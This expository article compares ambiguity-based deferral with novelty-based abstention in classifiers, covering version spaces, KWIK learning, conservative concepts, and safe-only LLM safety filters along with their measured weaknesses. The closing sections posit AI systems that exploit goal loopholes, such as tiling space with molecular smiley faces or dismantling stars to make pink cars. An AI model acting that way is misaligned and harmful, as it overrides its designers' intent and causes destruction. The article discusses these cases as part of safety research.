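# Deferring When Hypotheses Disagree versus Refusing Unfamiliar Inputs

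## Two questions a cautious learner can ask

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as benign and malignant for tumours. Developers train it on examples whose labels they know. An ordinary classifier then returns one of its labels for any input, including inputs it has no good basis for judging. A classifier with a reject option can also refuse to give a label, in which case a person takes over or the process stops. The option matters most where a wrong answer is much worse than a delayed one, and medical diagnosis is the usual example. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of the idea.

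The hard part is deciding when the system should refuse. In ambiguity-based deferral, it refuses when the explanations that fit its training data lead to different answers for the new input. In novelty-based abstention, it refuses when the input is unlike the training data, even if those explanations all lead to the same answer.

The two questions are easy to confuse. In a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted systems that find the cases their training data leave undecided. They compared this with another group's programme, which included detecting novel inputs and querying a human, and judged that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". The two checks agree on many inputs but give opposite results on others, as a toy example with four inputs shows.

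### What the training data leave open

The example comes from a story that alignment writers have long passed around. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does surprisingly well, but it has only learned to measure brightness, because the training photographs show every Soviet tank in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* uses a version in which the network must tell tanks from empty forest. The goal there is a learner that notices when more than one plausible idea fits the pictures, instead of one that keeps refining the first boundary it found.

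Suppose there are 1,000 training images, 500 of Soviet tanks and 500 of American tanks, with 100 features each. One feature records the type of tank and another records whether the image is bright. The other 98 describe the background, and each is randomly 0 or 1. As in the story, type and brightness are perfectly correlated.

A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps each input to an answer. Suppose the designer considers only two. The "type" hypothesis labels an image by the kind of tank in it. The "brightness" hypothesis labels every bright image Soviet and every dim one American. Both get all 1,000 images right, which makes both of them data-consistent hypotheses. The usual name for the set of all data-consistent hypotheses is the version space. If $H$ is the set of hypotheses under consideration and the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are the training inputs with their labels, the version space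 is

$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

In the idealised setting, where the labels contain no errors, a single mistake on the training data rules out a hypothesis for good, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). So $V$ can only shrink as data come in, but it may not shrink by much. A million more photographs taken under the same conditions would leave both "type" and "brightness" in $V$.

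The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two data-consistent hypotheses give different answers. In the notation of *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020),

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : \exists\, h, h' \in V,\ h(x) \neq h'(x)\}.$$

For the tank classifier, this region holds every American tank in sunshine and every Soviet tank under cloud. These make up half of all possible combinations of 0s and 1s, and none are in the training set. A learner that defers when hypotheses disagree asks or stops inside this region and answers everywhere else.

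When all the surviving hypotheses give the same answer, that answer is correct if the correct rule is among the hypotheses considered, an assumption called realizability. The correct rule fits any error-free training data, so it is never eliminated, and any answer the surviving hypotheses share must also be its answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener conclude that a classifier makes no errors on the inputs it answers if it refuses wherever the version space, the set of surviving hypotheses, is split. Without realizability, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer.

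Recent work keeps this construction and distinguishes agreement from correctness. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) starts from a few labelled pictures and a limit on how sharply a classifier's output can change between similar pictures. It uses these to compute which labels remain possible for each unlabelled picture, and the system answers only if a single label remains. All classifiers still consistent with this information then agree on the label, but it is only guaranteed to be correct under further conditions. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that copy an expert's actions and halt at the first disagreement.

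When the answers are numbers, disagreeing hypotheses give a range of possible predictions. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) gives a method for computing that range. The method tolerates a small number of bad training samples by keeping every hypothesis that fits all the other samples. In one of the paper's examples, every remaining hypothesis predicts a value either between −10 and −9 or between 9 and 10. Averaging those predictions could give a value near zero, which none of the hypotheses predicts.

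### How far an input lies from the data

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an input is. It may be an estimate of how dense the training data are near the input, or a distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, measured on the features that a trained network extracts. The designer uses only familiar data to set a cut-off that a high fraction of familiar inputs, typically 95%, will pass. Novelty-based abstention refuses every input beyond the cut-off.

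Recognising an unfamiliar input doesn't require labels. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a plot of tumour measurements, where an outlier stands out even if nobody marks which of the other points are malignant, whereas an ambiguous point is ambiguous only because of the labels around it. In the tank example, the learner could still compute every distance without any of the 1,000 labels, but the version space would be useless because nothing could eliminate a hypothesis.

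Both rules therefore depend on choices that the data do not settle: the set of hypotheses for deferral, and the distance measure and cut-off for novelty. The distance measure determines how much each feature counts.

### A format that either rule can fill

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ is an ordinary classifier. The selection function $g$ gives, for each input, the probability that the system releases $f$'s answer; in most cases it is simply 1 for "answer" and 0 for "refuse". Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system answers, and risk is the average loss on those inputs:

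$$\Phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}.$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a system that answers 900 inputs out of 1,000 and gets 9 of them wrong has 90% coverage and 1% risk. Either number is easy to improve alone, since a system can raise coverage by answering every input or lower risk by answering only a few easy ones.

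The definition of selective classification allows any reason for refusing. The pair carries out ambiguity-based deferral if $g$ is 1 exactly where the data-consistent hypotheses agree, and novelty-based abstention if $g$ is 1 exactly where the novelty score is below its cut-off. A good result for a selective classifier is therefore evidence for the particular rule it uses.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides refusals into "novelty rejection" and "ambiguity rejection", but only the first matches a category used here. Novelty rejection corresponds to novelty-based abstention, and Hendrickx and colleagues observe that it can run as a filter in front of the classifier, without consulting it. Ambiguity rejection is different from deferring when hypotheses disagree. It covers regions where the classes overlap, so that the same measurements can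 have different labels, and regions where the true relationship lies outside the hypothesis space. The surviving hypotheses may all agree that the odds are even in the first kind of region, and may all make the same mistake in the second.

### Low confidence is a third signal

Deep-learning systems often refuse for another reason, low confidence. A neural network usually assigns a probability to each label, and a simple rejector like the one in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) refuses when the largest probability is below a threshold.

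Hüllermeier and Waegeman use coins to show that the same probability can reflect different states of knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, also gets one half by averaging over the possible biases. More tosses would teach the second person a lot about the coin's bias, which the first person already knows.

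A standard formula, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use in their analysis, takes the total apart. Writing $\omega$ for a hypothesis and $D$ for the training data, it reads

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{H}[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{I}[Y; \omega \mid x, D]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\mathbb{H}[Y \mid x, \omega]\big]}_{\text{average doubt within each hypothesis}}.$$

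Here $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that reaches 1 bit for an even two-way choice. Each coin below has a total entropy of 1 bit. For the fair coin, disagreement contributes 0 and doubt within the single hypothesis contributes 1. For the wholly unknown coin, disagreement contributes about 0.28 and doubt within the hypotheses about 0.72. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, each hypothesis fixes the outcome, so the entire bit is disagreement. The same is true of the American tank in sunshine if "type" and "brightness" carry equal weight.

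Averaging over hypotheses at least makes the tank's classification uncertain. A single network has no other hypotheses to average over, so if it has learned to classify tanks by brightness, it can label the sunlit American tank Soviet with full confidence.

Low confidence also doesn't always mean that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a distance score measures whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training, while a confidence score measures how unsure the model is about which known label to assign. They tested the difference on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The models were markedly less certain about ImageNet pictures that show several objects than about the rest, even though these pictures come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues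 used confidence to tell these pictures from pictures of classes absent in training, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models were also as confident about striped textures from a collection outside the training data as they were about familiar images.

Mukhoti and colleagues add that a single network's confidence on an unfamiliar input depends partly on chance. They trained five networks on the same toy data, and away from that data, confidence could be high or low depending on the network. Disagreement among the five was high only on unfamiliar inputs. Such a group of models, called an ensemble, is a rough sample of the version space, and in this toy problem its disagreement could also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

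There is some evidence that disagreement is the better signal where one can compute it. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, built an approximate version of the disagreement rule for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. This version consistently performed better than the traditional method of refusing inputs close to the decision boundary.

### Four inputs for the tank classifier

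Back to the 1,000 images. Let the novelty score be the number of features in which an input differs from its nearest training image.

An ordinary new image, such as a Soviet tank in sunshine, matches 500 training images on type and brightness. It differs from each of them in an average of 49 of the 98 background features, with a standard deviation of about 5. The closest of those images is roughly three standard deviations below the average, which gives a score of about 34. The score varies a little from image to image, and 36 is the lowest cut-off that lets at least 95% of ordinary images through.

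The next input is an American tank in sunshine. It differs from every Soviet training image in type and from every American one in brightness, so it has exactly one mismatch with each of the 1,000 images. One mismatch is small against a spread of 5, so the score is again about 34. But the hypotheses disagree, because "type" gives American and "brightness" gives Soviet.

The next image shows a Soviet tank in sunshine in a desert. Thirty of its background features take values that never occurred in training (for example, a 2 where every training image has a 0 or a 1), so it differs from every training image on those 30. On the other 68 background features, the closest training image differs in about 21, which brings the score to about 51. Both hypotheses correctly label the tank Soviet.

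The last input is a sunlit tractor, which the "type" rule classifies as Soviet. Forty of its features have unseen values, and the nearest match on the other 58 differs in about 17, so about 57 features differ in total. Both hypotheses again label it Soviet, and both are wrong. The correct answer is not among the labels, so realizability fails for this input and the guarantee that depends on it no longer holds.

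| Input | Nearest distance | "Type" / "brightness" | Ambiguity-based deferral | Novelty-based abstention (cut-off 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | about 34 | Soviet / Soviet | answers, correctly | answers, correctly |
| US tank, sun | about 34 | US / Soviet | defers | answers; wrong if the classifier uses brightness |
| Soviet tank, sun, desert | about 51 | Soviet / Soviet | answers, correctly | refuses |
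| Sunlit tractor | about 57 | Soviet / Soviet | answers, wrongly | refuses |

A single network that had learned brightness could label all four Soviet with high confidence, so a confidence threshold might stop none of them.

On test images like the training set, deferral answers everything and the novelty rule answers more than 95%, so these tests would give no warning of the results in the second row. Suppose the army then moves to a place where weather and tank type are unrelated. Half the images now fall in the disagreement region, so deferral answers only 50% of them. The novelty rule still answers about 95%, and if its classifier uses brightness, about half of those answers are wrong.

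The result in the third row depends on the designer having considered only two hypotheses. A third could be "Soviet if the image is bright and every background value is one seen in training, otherwise American". This rule is odd, but it fits all 1,000 images and labels the desert tank American. If it were included, the hypotheses would disagree about the desert tank, so the learner would defer there as well, and on the tractor.

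## The case for deferring only when hypotheses disagree

The argument for ambiguity-based deferral begins with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On Arbital, he imagines a person who notices that the labelled tank photographs could illustrate tanks, sunny days or bright images. The person asks "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", or makes new pictures to distinguish between them.

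A learner can ask many questions without discovering that its rule is wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, the learner settles on brightness as the sign of a tank, then tries to find the exact boundary by showing the user random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't understand what the learner is doing and truthfully answers "not a tank" each time. The learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks, which is a more precise version of the wrong rule. Asking about one picture of an empty forest in sunshine would have exposed the mistake.

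Taylor and colleagues call the missing skill inductive ambiguity identification, and they want the system to query the user "only when necessary". They require that, after a certain period, the system make no significant mistakes at all. A method that is right 95% of the time doesn't meet this standard, because a single error could do great harm. They also want the guarantee to hold when the inputs change. For example, the Soviets might hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones, so deploying the system would change its inputs.

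A commenter on Yudkowsky's page doubted that any of this needs a special learning method. The commenter argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, so the hard part would be giving the system a goal that leads it to ask. The reply was that a system using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume it has already solved that problem. This is a good answer for a system that learns from scratch, but it is weaker if the system is built on a model that already predicts people well.

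### Why agreement is enough

The central argument rests on realizability, the assumption that the correct rule is in $H$. Error-free training data never eliminate the correct rule, so any answer that all the surviving hypotheses share is correct, regardless of where the input came from or how far it is from the training data. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) includes an example in which the learner predicts the distance from any position on a flat plane to a fixed hidden point. Suppose the learner measures a distance of 5 at (0, 0) and again at (6, 0). Only two locations for the hidden point fit both measurements, (3, 4) and (3, −4). These are mirror images across the line through the measurements, so they give the same distance from any position on that line. The learner can therefore predict 1,000.008 at (1003, 0) with certainty, although the nearest measurement is 997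 units away. At (3, 1), almost directly between the two measurements, one candidate gives 3 and the other gives 5. A novelty rule based on distance would refuse (1003, 0) and accept (3, 1), even though the learner has to guess at (3, 1).

Coverage, however, does depend on the test inputs resembling the training inputs. In the tank example, the army's move halved coverage but caused no errors. A more hostile change could reduce coverage to zero, still without causing errors.

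El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy can answer more inputs and still guarantee no errors. Suppose a strategy gives $h_1$'s answer to an input on which two surviving hypotheses, $h_1$ and $h_2$, differ. The training data fit $h_2$ equally well, so $h_2$ may be the correct rule, in which case the answer is wrong. Deferring only on such inputs is enough, because refusing any others, for instance for being unfamiliar, would lose correct answers without preventing any errors. This all assumes that $H$ contains the correct rule.

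### Asking and deleting

Li, Littman and Walsh turned the rule into a learning procedure within a framework called "Knows What It Knows", or KWIK. An adversary picks the correct hypothesis from $H$ and then presents inputs one at a time, in any order. For each input, the learner either predicts or outputs $\perp$, meaning "I don't know". It sees the correct label only after outputting $\perp$. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the probability of failure may not exceed $\delta$. The number of times the learner outputs $\perp$ must also stay within a fixed bound.

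For a finite set of deterministic hypotheses and error-free labels, the algorithm is simple:

1. Start with $V = H$.
2. When an input arrives, compute the answer that each hypothesis in $V$ gives.
3. If the answers are all the same, predict that answer.
4. If they differ, ask for the label and delete every hypothesis that gave a different one.

This learner asks at most $|H| - 1$ questions. Each question removes at least one hypothesis from $V$, because the learner asks only when at least two hypotheses in $V$ give different answers, and at most one of those answers is correct. After $q$ questions, at most $|H| - q$ hypotheses remain. The learner never removes the correct rule, so at least one hypothesis always remains. Therefore $1 \le |H| - q$, which gives $q \le |H| - 1$.

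This run uses five hypotheses for the tank problem, all of which fit the 1,000 training images. "Type", which is the correct rule, and "brightness" are the same as before. "Joint" labels an image Soviet only if it shows a Soviet tank and is bright, while "either" labels it Soviet if it shows a Soviet tank, is bright, or both. "Familiar", the odd rule from before, is "brightness" with the added condition that every background value appeared in training.

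| Input | Hypotheses giving Soviet | Hypotheses giving US | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | all five | none | answers Soviet |
| US tank, sun | brightness, either, familiar | type, joint | asks, then deletes "brightness", "either" and "familiar" |
| Soviet tank, sun, desert | type, joint | none | answers Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloud | type | joint | asks, then deletes "joint" |

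After two questions, only "type" was left, and the learner answered everything from then on. It labelled the desert tank without having seen a desert because its question about a different picture had removed the only hypothesis that treated deserts differently. If the desert tank had come first, the learner would have asked about it and needed three questions.

Some sets of five hypotheses can require all four questions. Suppose exactly one of five switches turns on a lamp, and the learner must predict whether a given switch does. Asking about a switch that doesn't turn on the lamp rules out only that switch.

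The bound is most useful when there are many possible inputs but few hypotheses. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the learner defers at most 89 times. A learner that made predictions only for groups it had already seen, the strictest possible novelty rule, might have to defer on all 1,024.

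The learner has to ask more questions when labels are noisy, because one mismatch no longer rules a hypothesis out. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the learner needs about $\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ tosses, or 185 for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. For linear functions of $d$ variables, the bound on the number of questions rises from $d$ without noise to roughly $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ with noise.

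### Learning first and answering later

The idea is older than KWIK. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, study learners that train on random examples and then output a program with three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its program never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always outputs "I don't know" would qualify, so they also require that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the program outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples.

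Rivest and Sloan's running example is the American tax definition of a dependent, which is too complicated to learn all at once. A teacher breaks it into simple parts, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches them one at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, and gives a value only when all the candidates agree. It may therefore answer "I don't know" instead of misclassifying a case like an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. The learner can also trace an "I don't know" to a particular part of the definition and ask the teacher for more help with it. Rivest and Sloan thought that keeping all the candidates was the "philosophically correct way to do inductive inference", because a counterexample to one's favourite theory can always turn up.

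El-Yaniv and Wiener call their own zero-error method the consistent selective strategy. What they had to show was that it doesn't refuse nearly everything. For $m$ random training examples and a finite $H$, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|H| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof starts with the groups of hypotheses whose members all agree on less than a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. Such a group can be the version space only if all $m$ training examples fall where its members agree, since any other example would eliminate at least one of them. The chance of that is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $2^{|H|}$ such groups, so the chance that any of them is the version space is at most $2^{|H|} e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$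 gives the bound.

With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, a training set of 100,000 examples guarantees 99.3% coverage, but 1,000 examples guarantee only about 30%. An ordinary classifier needs far fewer examples because its requirement grows with the logarithm of $|H|$. It has to find only one accurate hypothesis. The selective strategy answers only when all the hypotheses that fit the training data agree, and each of them may be wrong in a different place. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some problems, no zero-error strategy does better than this one by more than a constant factor.

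The coverage guarantee is for inputs from the training distribution. The absence of errors holds for any input at all.

### When the questions don't stop

Many natural hypothesis sets are infinite, and then $|H| - 1$ does not limit the number of questions. Take the rules that label a number positive if it lies between 0 and some unknown endpoint $a$, where $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the true endpoint is 0 and the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each answer is "negative", but endpoints below that input remain possible, and the rules with those endpoints disagree about the next input, so the learner has to ask about every input in the sequence.

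This happens only with an unhelpful sequence of inputs. If the inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, then after $m$ labelled examples the interval that could still contain the endpoint has an average length of at most $2/(m+1)$. After 999 examples, a new input lands in that interval about once in 500 tries.

Random inputs don't always help, though. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe two arcs in a plane that bulge towards each other, one holding all the positive points and the other all the negative ones. The hypotheses are straight lines that separate the two classes. Because the arcs curve, some line can cut off the stretch between any two neighbouring training points and still classify all the training points correctly. The lines that fit the training data therefore disagree about practically every new point, and coverage is zero however large the training set. Balsubramani (2015) remarks in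 *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that straight lines are a poor match for such curved data. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful coverage guarantee for points that come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Their test is also practical for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to the training set, first as a positive and then as a negative, and refuses if a straight boundary can separate the classes both times.

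Another reply is to tolerate a few errors. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, begins with a larger version of the lamp problem, in which exactly one string of $n$ bits is positive. A learner that may never be wrong can need $2^n - 1$ questions, over a million for 20 bits, but one that is allowed a single mistake needs none, because it can answer "negative" until it is corrected.

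Their general method for one mistake looks at how the surviving hypotheses split. If fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them give the less common answer, the learner goes with the majority, and otherwise it asks. Every question removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, so there can be at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ questions before the mistake. The mistake itself leaves fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses, so the strict procedure can finish with at most that many further questions. The total is at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$, and a refinement brings it down to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the bound is

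$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

With a million hypotheses, a learner allowed no mistakes asks at most 999,999 questions. Allowing one mistake lowers that limit to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300. A learner allowed 20 mistakes can follow the majority every time and never ask.

This reduction in deferrals depends on the learner finding out the correct label after every input, including those it answers, as it does in Sayedi and colleagues' setting. A learner that sometimes guesses needs those labels to notice its mistakes, whereas a strict KWIK learner can do without them on the inputs it answers because its answers are never wrong. Accepting some mistakes in order to defer less often also makes little sense where one error could be a disaster, which is the case Taylor and colleagues care about most.

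Computation is also a difficulty, because the simple algorithm consults every hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets, such as small finite ones or linear functions of a few variables. For linear classifiers with a clear gap between the classes, Sayedi and colleagues avoid consulting every hypothesis by sampling from the version space to estimate how the remaining hypotheses split.

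### When the correct rule is missing

All the zero-error guarantees assume realizability, and most of the serious objections are aimed there. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk published by MIRI, Jessica Taylor calls it one of the main problems with KWIK: the real universe won't be among a learner's hypotheses, because those hypotheses have to fit in its head. The procedure does have a crude alarm, since a version space with no hypotheses left proves that the correct rule was never in it. But the alarm needs labels, and the learner gets labels only when its hypotheses disagree. If they share a mistake, it never asks. (The tractor, for which no correct label exists, is an extreme case.)

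Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow even the best available hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. An efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards. But learning can be much slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the hypotheses are linear.

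The selective strategy has a similar extension. Wiener and El-Yaniv aim to match the best hypothesis in $H$ on the inputs the system answers. Instead of keeping only hypotheses with no training errors, the learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is close to the lowest one. In Balsubramani's account, "close" means within

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d \ln(2em/d) + \ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}},$$

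where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of hypotheses is. Straight lines in a plane have $d = 3$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 33 percentage points, so if the best line makes 5% errors, the learner must keep every line that makes up to 38%. It must also refuse wherever any of those lines disagree. A million examples reduce the margin to about 4 points.

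This version also loses the most distinctive part of the original argument, that agreement with the best hypothesis is a reason for confidence even far from the data. The best hypothesis is now the one with the fewest errors on average over the training distribution, and it may do badly on inputs from outside that distribution.

Taylor's talk suggests a different way to relax the assumption. Let $P$ be the true probability distribution over possible rules and $Q$ the distribution that the designer gives the system. The system may start with the wrong probabilities as long as

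$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k} P(f) \quad \text{for every rule } f.$$

If $k$ is 100, for example, the system must assign a probability of at least 1/200 to a rule whose true probability is one half. Taylor reported early results in which a learner could do fairly well under this condition while avoiding catastrophic behaviour, at least in some cases where it receives labels as it goes along. The condition can still hold if the designer badly underrates the correct rule, but no value of $k$ satisfies it if the designer leaves that rule out, because the rule then has a probability of zero.

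## The case for refusing whatever is unlike the training data

Novelty-based abstention doesn't need the correct rule to be among the hypotheses, because it doesn't use hypotheses. It could therefore refuse the sunlit tractor, even though both of the tank classifier's hypotheses labelled it Soviet.

Alignment writers came to a similar idea while asking how to give a powerful system a goal by example. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a concept that is simple and also counts as few things as possible as positive. Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit:

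| Rule | Numbers from 1 to 100 that it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also accepts −1 and $9^{999}$, which are very unlike the examples. The list of four numbers accepts the least, but it isn't simple and can never accept anything new. A conservative learner would choose one of the two rules in between. Arbital gives no formula for how much simplicity to give up for a narrower rule.

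Taylor and colleagues apply the idea to a system that makes objects. It is trained on scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and the designer asks it for a screwdriver. With the simplest concept that fits the data, it might produce an extremely tiny one, since tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to make. With the narrowest concept, it might report that it can't make a screwdriver, because it can't copy any of the 10,000 as precisely as they were scanned. The designer wants a fairly average screwdriver, which calls for a concept between these two. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether such intermediate concepts have anything in common beyond matching people's intuitions.

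### Harms that nobody listed

The main reason to refuse whatever is unlike the training data is that designers can't list every way a new case might be harmful. In Arbital's example, a system has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The designer shows it five burritos and five other objects. If none of the other objects contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that separates the two groups might still allow the toxin. The designer could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then make one with ricin. If the designer added a negative example for ricin too, the system could still make a burrito with radioactive iodine-131.

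A conservative learner relies on the positive examples instead. The five burritos contain no poison of any kind, including poisons the designer has never heard of, so a new burrito that closely resembles them probably contains none either.

This approach depends on what counts as a close resemblance. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one in a photograph, so Arbital proposes that the system compare the burritos themselves, as represented in its world model, rather than their images. The concept must also allow a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five. A suitable distance measure would therefore give little weight to the arrangement of beans and a lot to a trace of toxin. Choosing that measure takes some knowledge of which differences are dangerous, so conservatism reduces the designer's work but doesn't eliminate it.

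Computer security has used a version of this argument since the 1960s. In a 1975 paper (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommend "fail-safe defaults", which means that a computer should deny access unless a rule permits it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and denying access to those is safer. Mistakes are also easier to find, because a user soon complains if the designer forgets to permit something, but people may not notice if the designer forgets to forbid something. Similarly, a positive example missing from the training data would cause a visible refusal, while a missing negative example could cause an error that goes unnoticed. The comparison isn't perfect, because an access list can name exactly what it permits, while a learner has to extend permission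 to things that nobody has named.

Roboticists give the same reason. According to *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), robots that learn by imitation are taking on longer and more complex tasks, and they fail in ways that are hard to predict. The paper's method therefore learns to detect failures from successful runs alone. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) applies the rule in its simplest form. A monitor computes a score from the robot's recent observations and actions, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a cut-off $\lambda$ that the designers set using successful runs.

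### Filters that have seen only safe text

This approach has had a larger test in language models. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful text, but people keep inventing new attacks. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that a filter should model what is safe instead of listing harms. They trained their filter, T3, on about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. When set to catch 95% of the posts in a collection of offensive social-media posts, T3 also flagged 2% of harmless prompts. The best competing filter, the commercial service Perspective API, flagged 52% of harmless prompts at the same catch rate.

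This result probably overstates how well the method works. The harmless prompts were instructions for chatbots, so T3 may have partly detected the difference between an instruction and a social-media post. It did much worse on some collections of harmful requests. On one of them, XSTest, the better of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.68, while DuoGuard, a filter trained on known harms, reached 0.84.

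T3 also needs its safe examples to be safe. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of chatbot replies, treating the reply people preferred as the "safe" one. Many of these "safe" replies contained profanity, and some pairs differed by only a word. Neither T3 nor any other filter they tried did better than chance.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors trained only on safe text with a simple classifier also trained on labelled harmful text. All of them used a language model's internal activity as input. On the five larger models, the best safe-only detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.94, and the classifier reached 0.97 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues regard this difference as the tradeoff for not assuming that the designer knows the harms in advance, and think it reasonable where that assumption is unreliable. The comparison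 doesn't show how the classifier would do on a new kind of harm, where a safe-only detector should have the advantage.

In a harder test that added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources, one of the safe-only detectors had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rank harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the harmful text and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. But this correction uses labelled examples of harm, which the method was meant to avoid.

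Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their detector can learn the shape of the safe data from a limited sample. They point out that this doesn't establish whether harmful inputs fall outside that shape, which also depends on the harmful inputs. The case for refusing unfamiliar inputs therefore has no equivalent of the zero-error guarantee for deferral. It also assumes that harmful inputs look different from safe ones under the chosen measure.

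### Conservative plans

Arbital extends the idea from what a system makes to how it makes it. A conservative planner prefers steps like those in plans that people have already approved. To make a burrito, it would buy the ingredients and cook them, even if it could build the burrito with nanomachinery. If it had seen human players walk around in a video game, and then had to move a box across a room with a character that can fly, it would walk.

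An early proposal in AI alignment was to train a system on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A system that learned the simplest matching concept might fill all space with tiny molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept might require smiles on real human heads that are experiencing pleasure, and a conservative planner might produce those smiles only by familiar means, but those means include giving people heroin. Arbital presents this outcome as closer to the intended goal than the molecular faces, but not as a solution.

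Conservative planning can also serve as a backup when another safeguard fails. Suppose a designer tells a system to limit its side effects, but a loophole in the definition of a side effect lets the system turn everything within reach into pink cars. That plan would need steps like taking stars apart for material. No approved plan has ever included such a step, so a conservative planner would not carry it out automatically.

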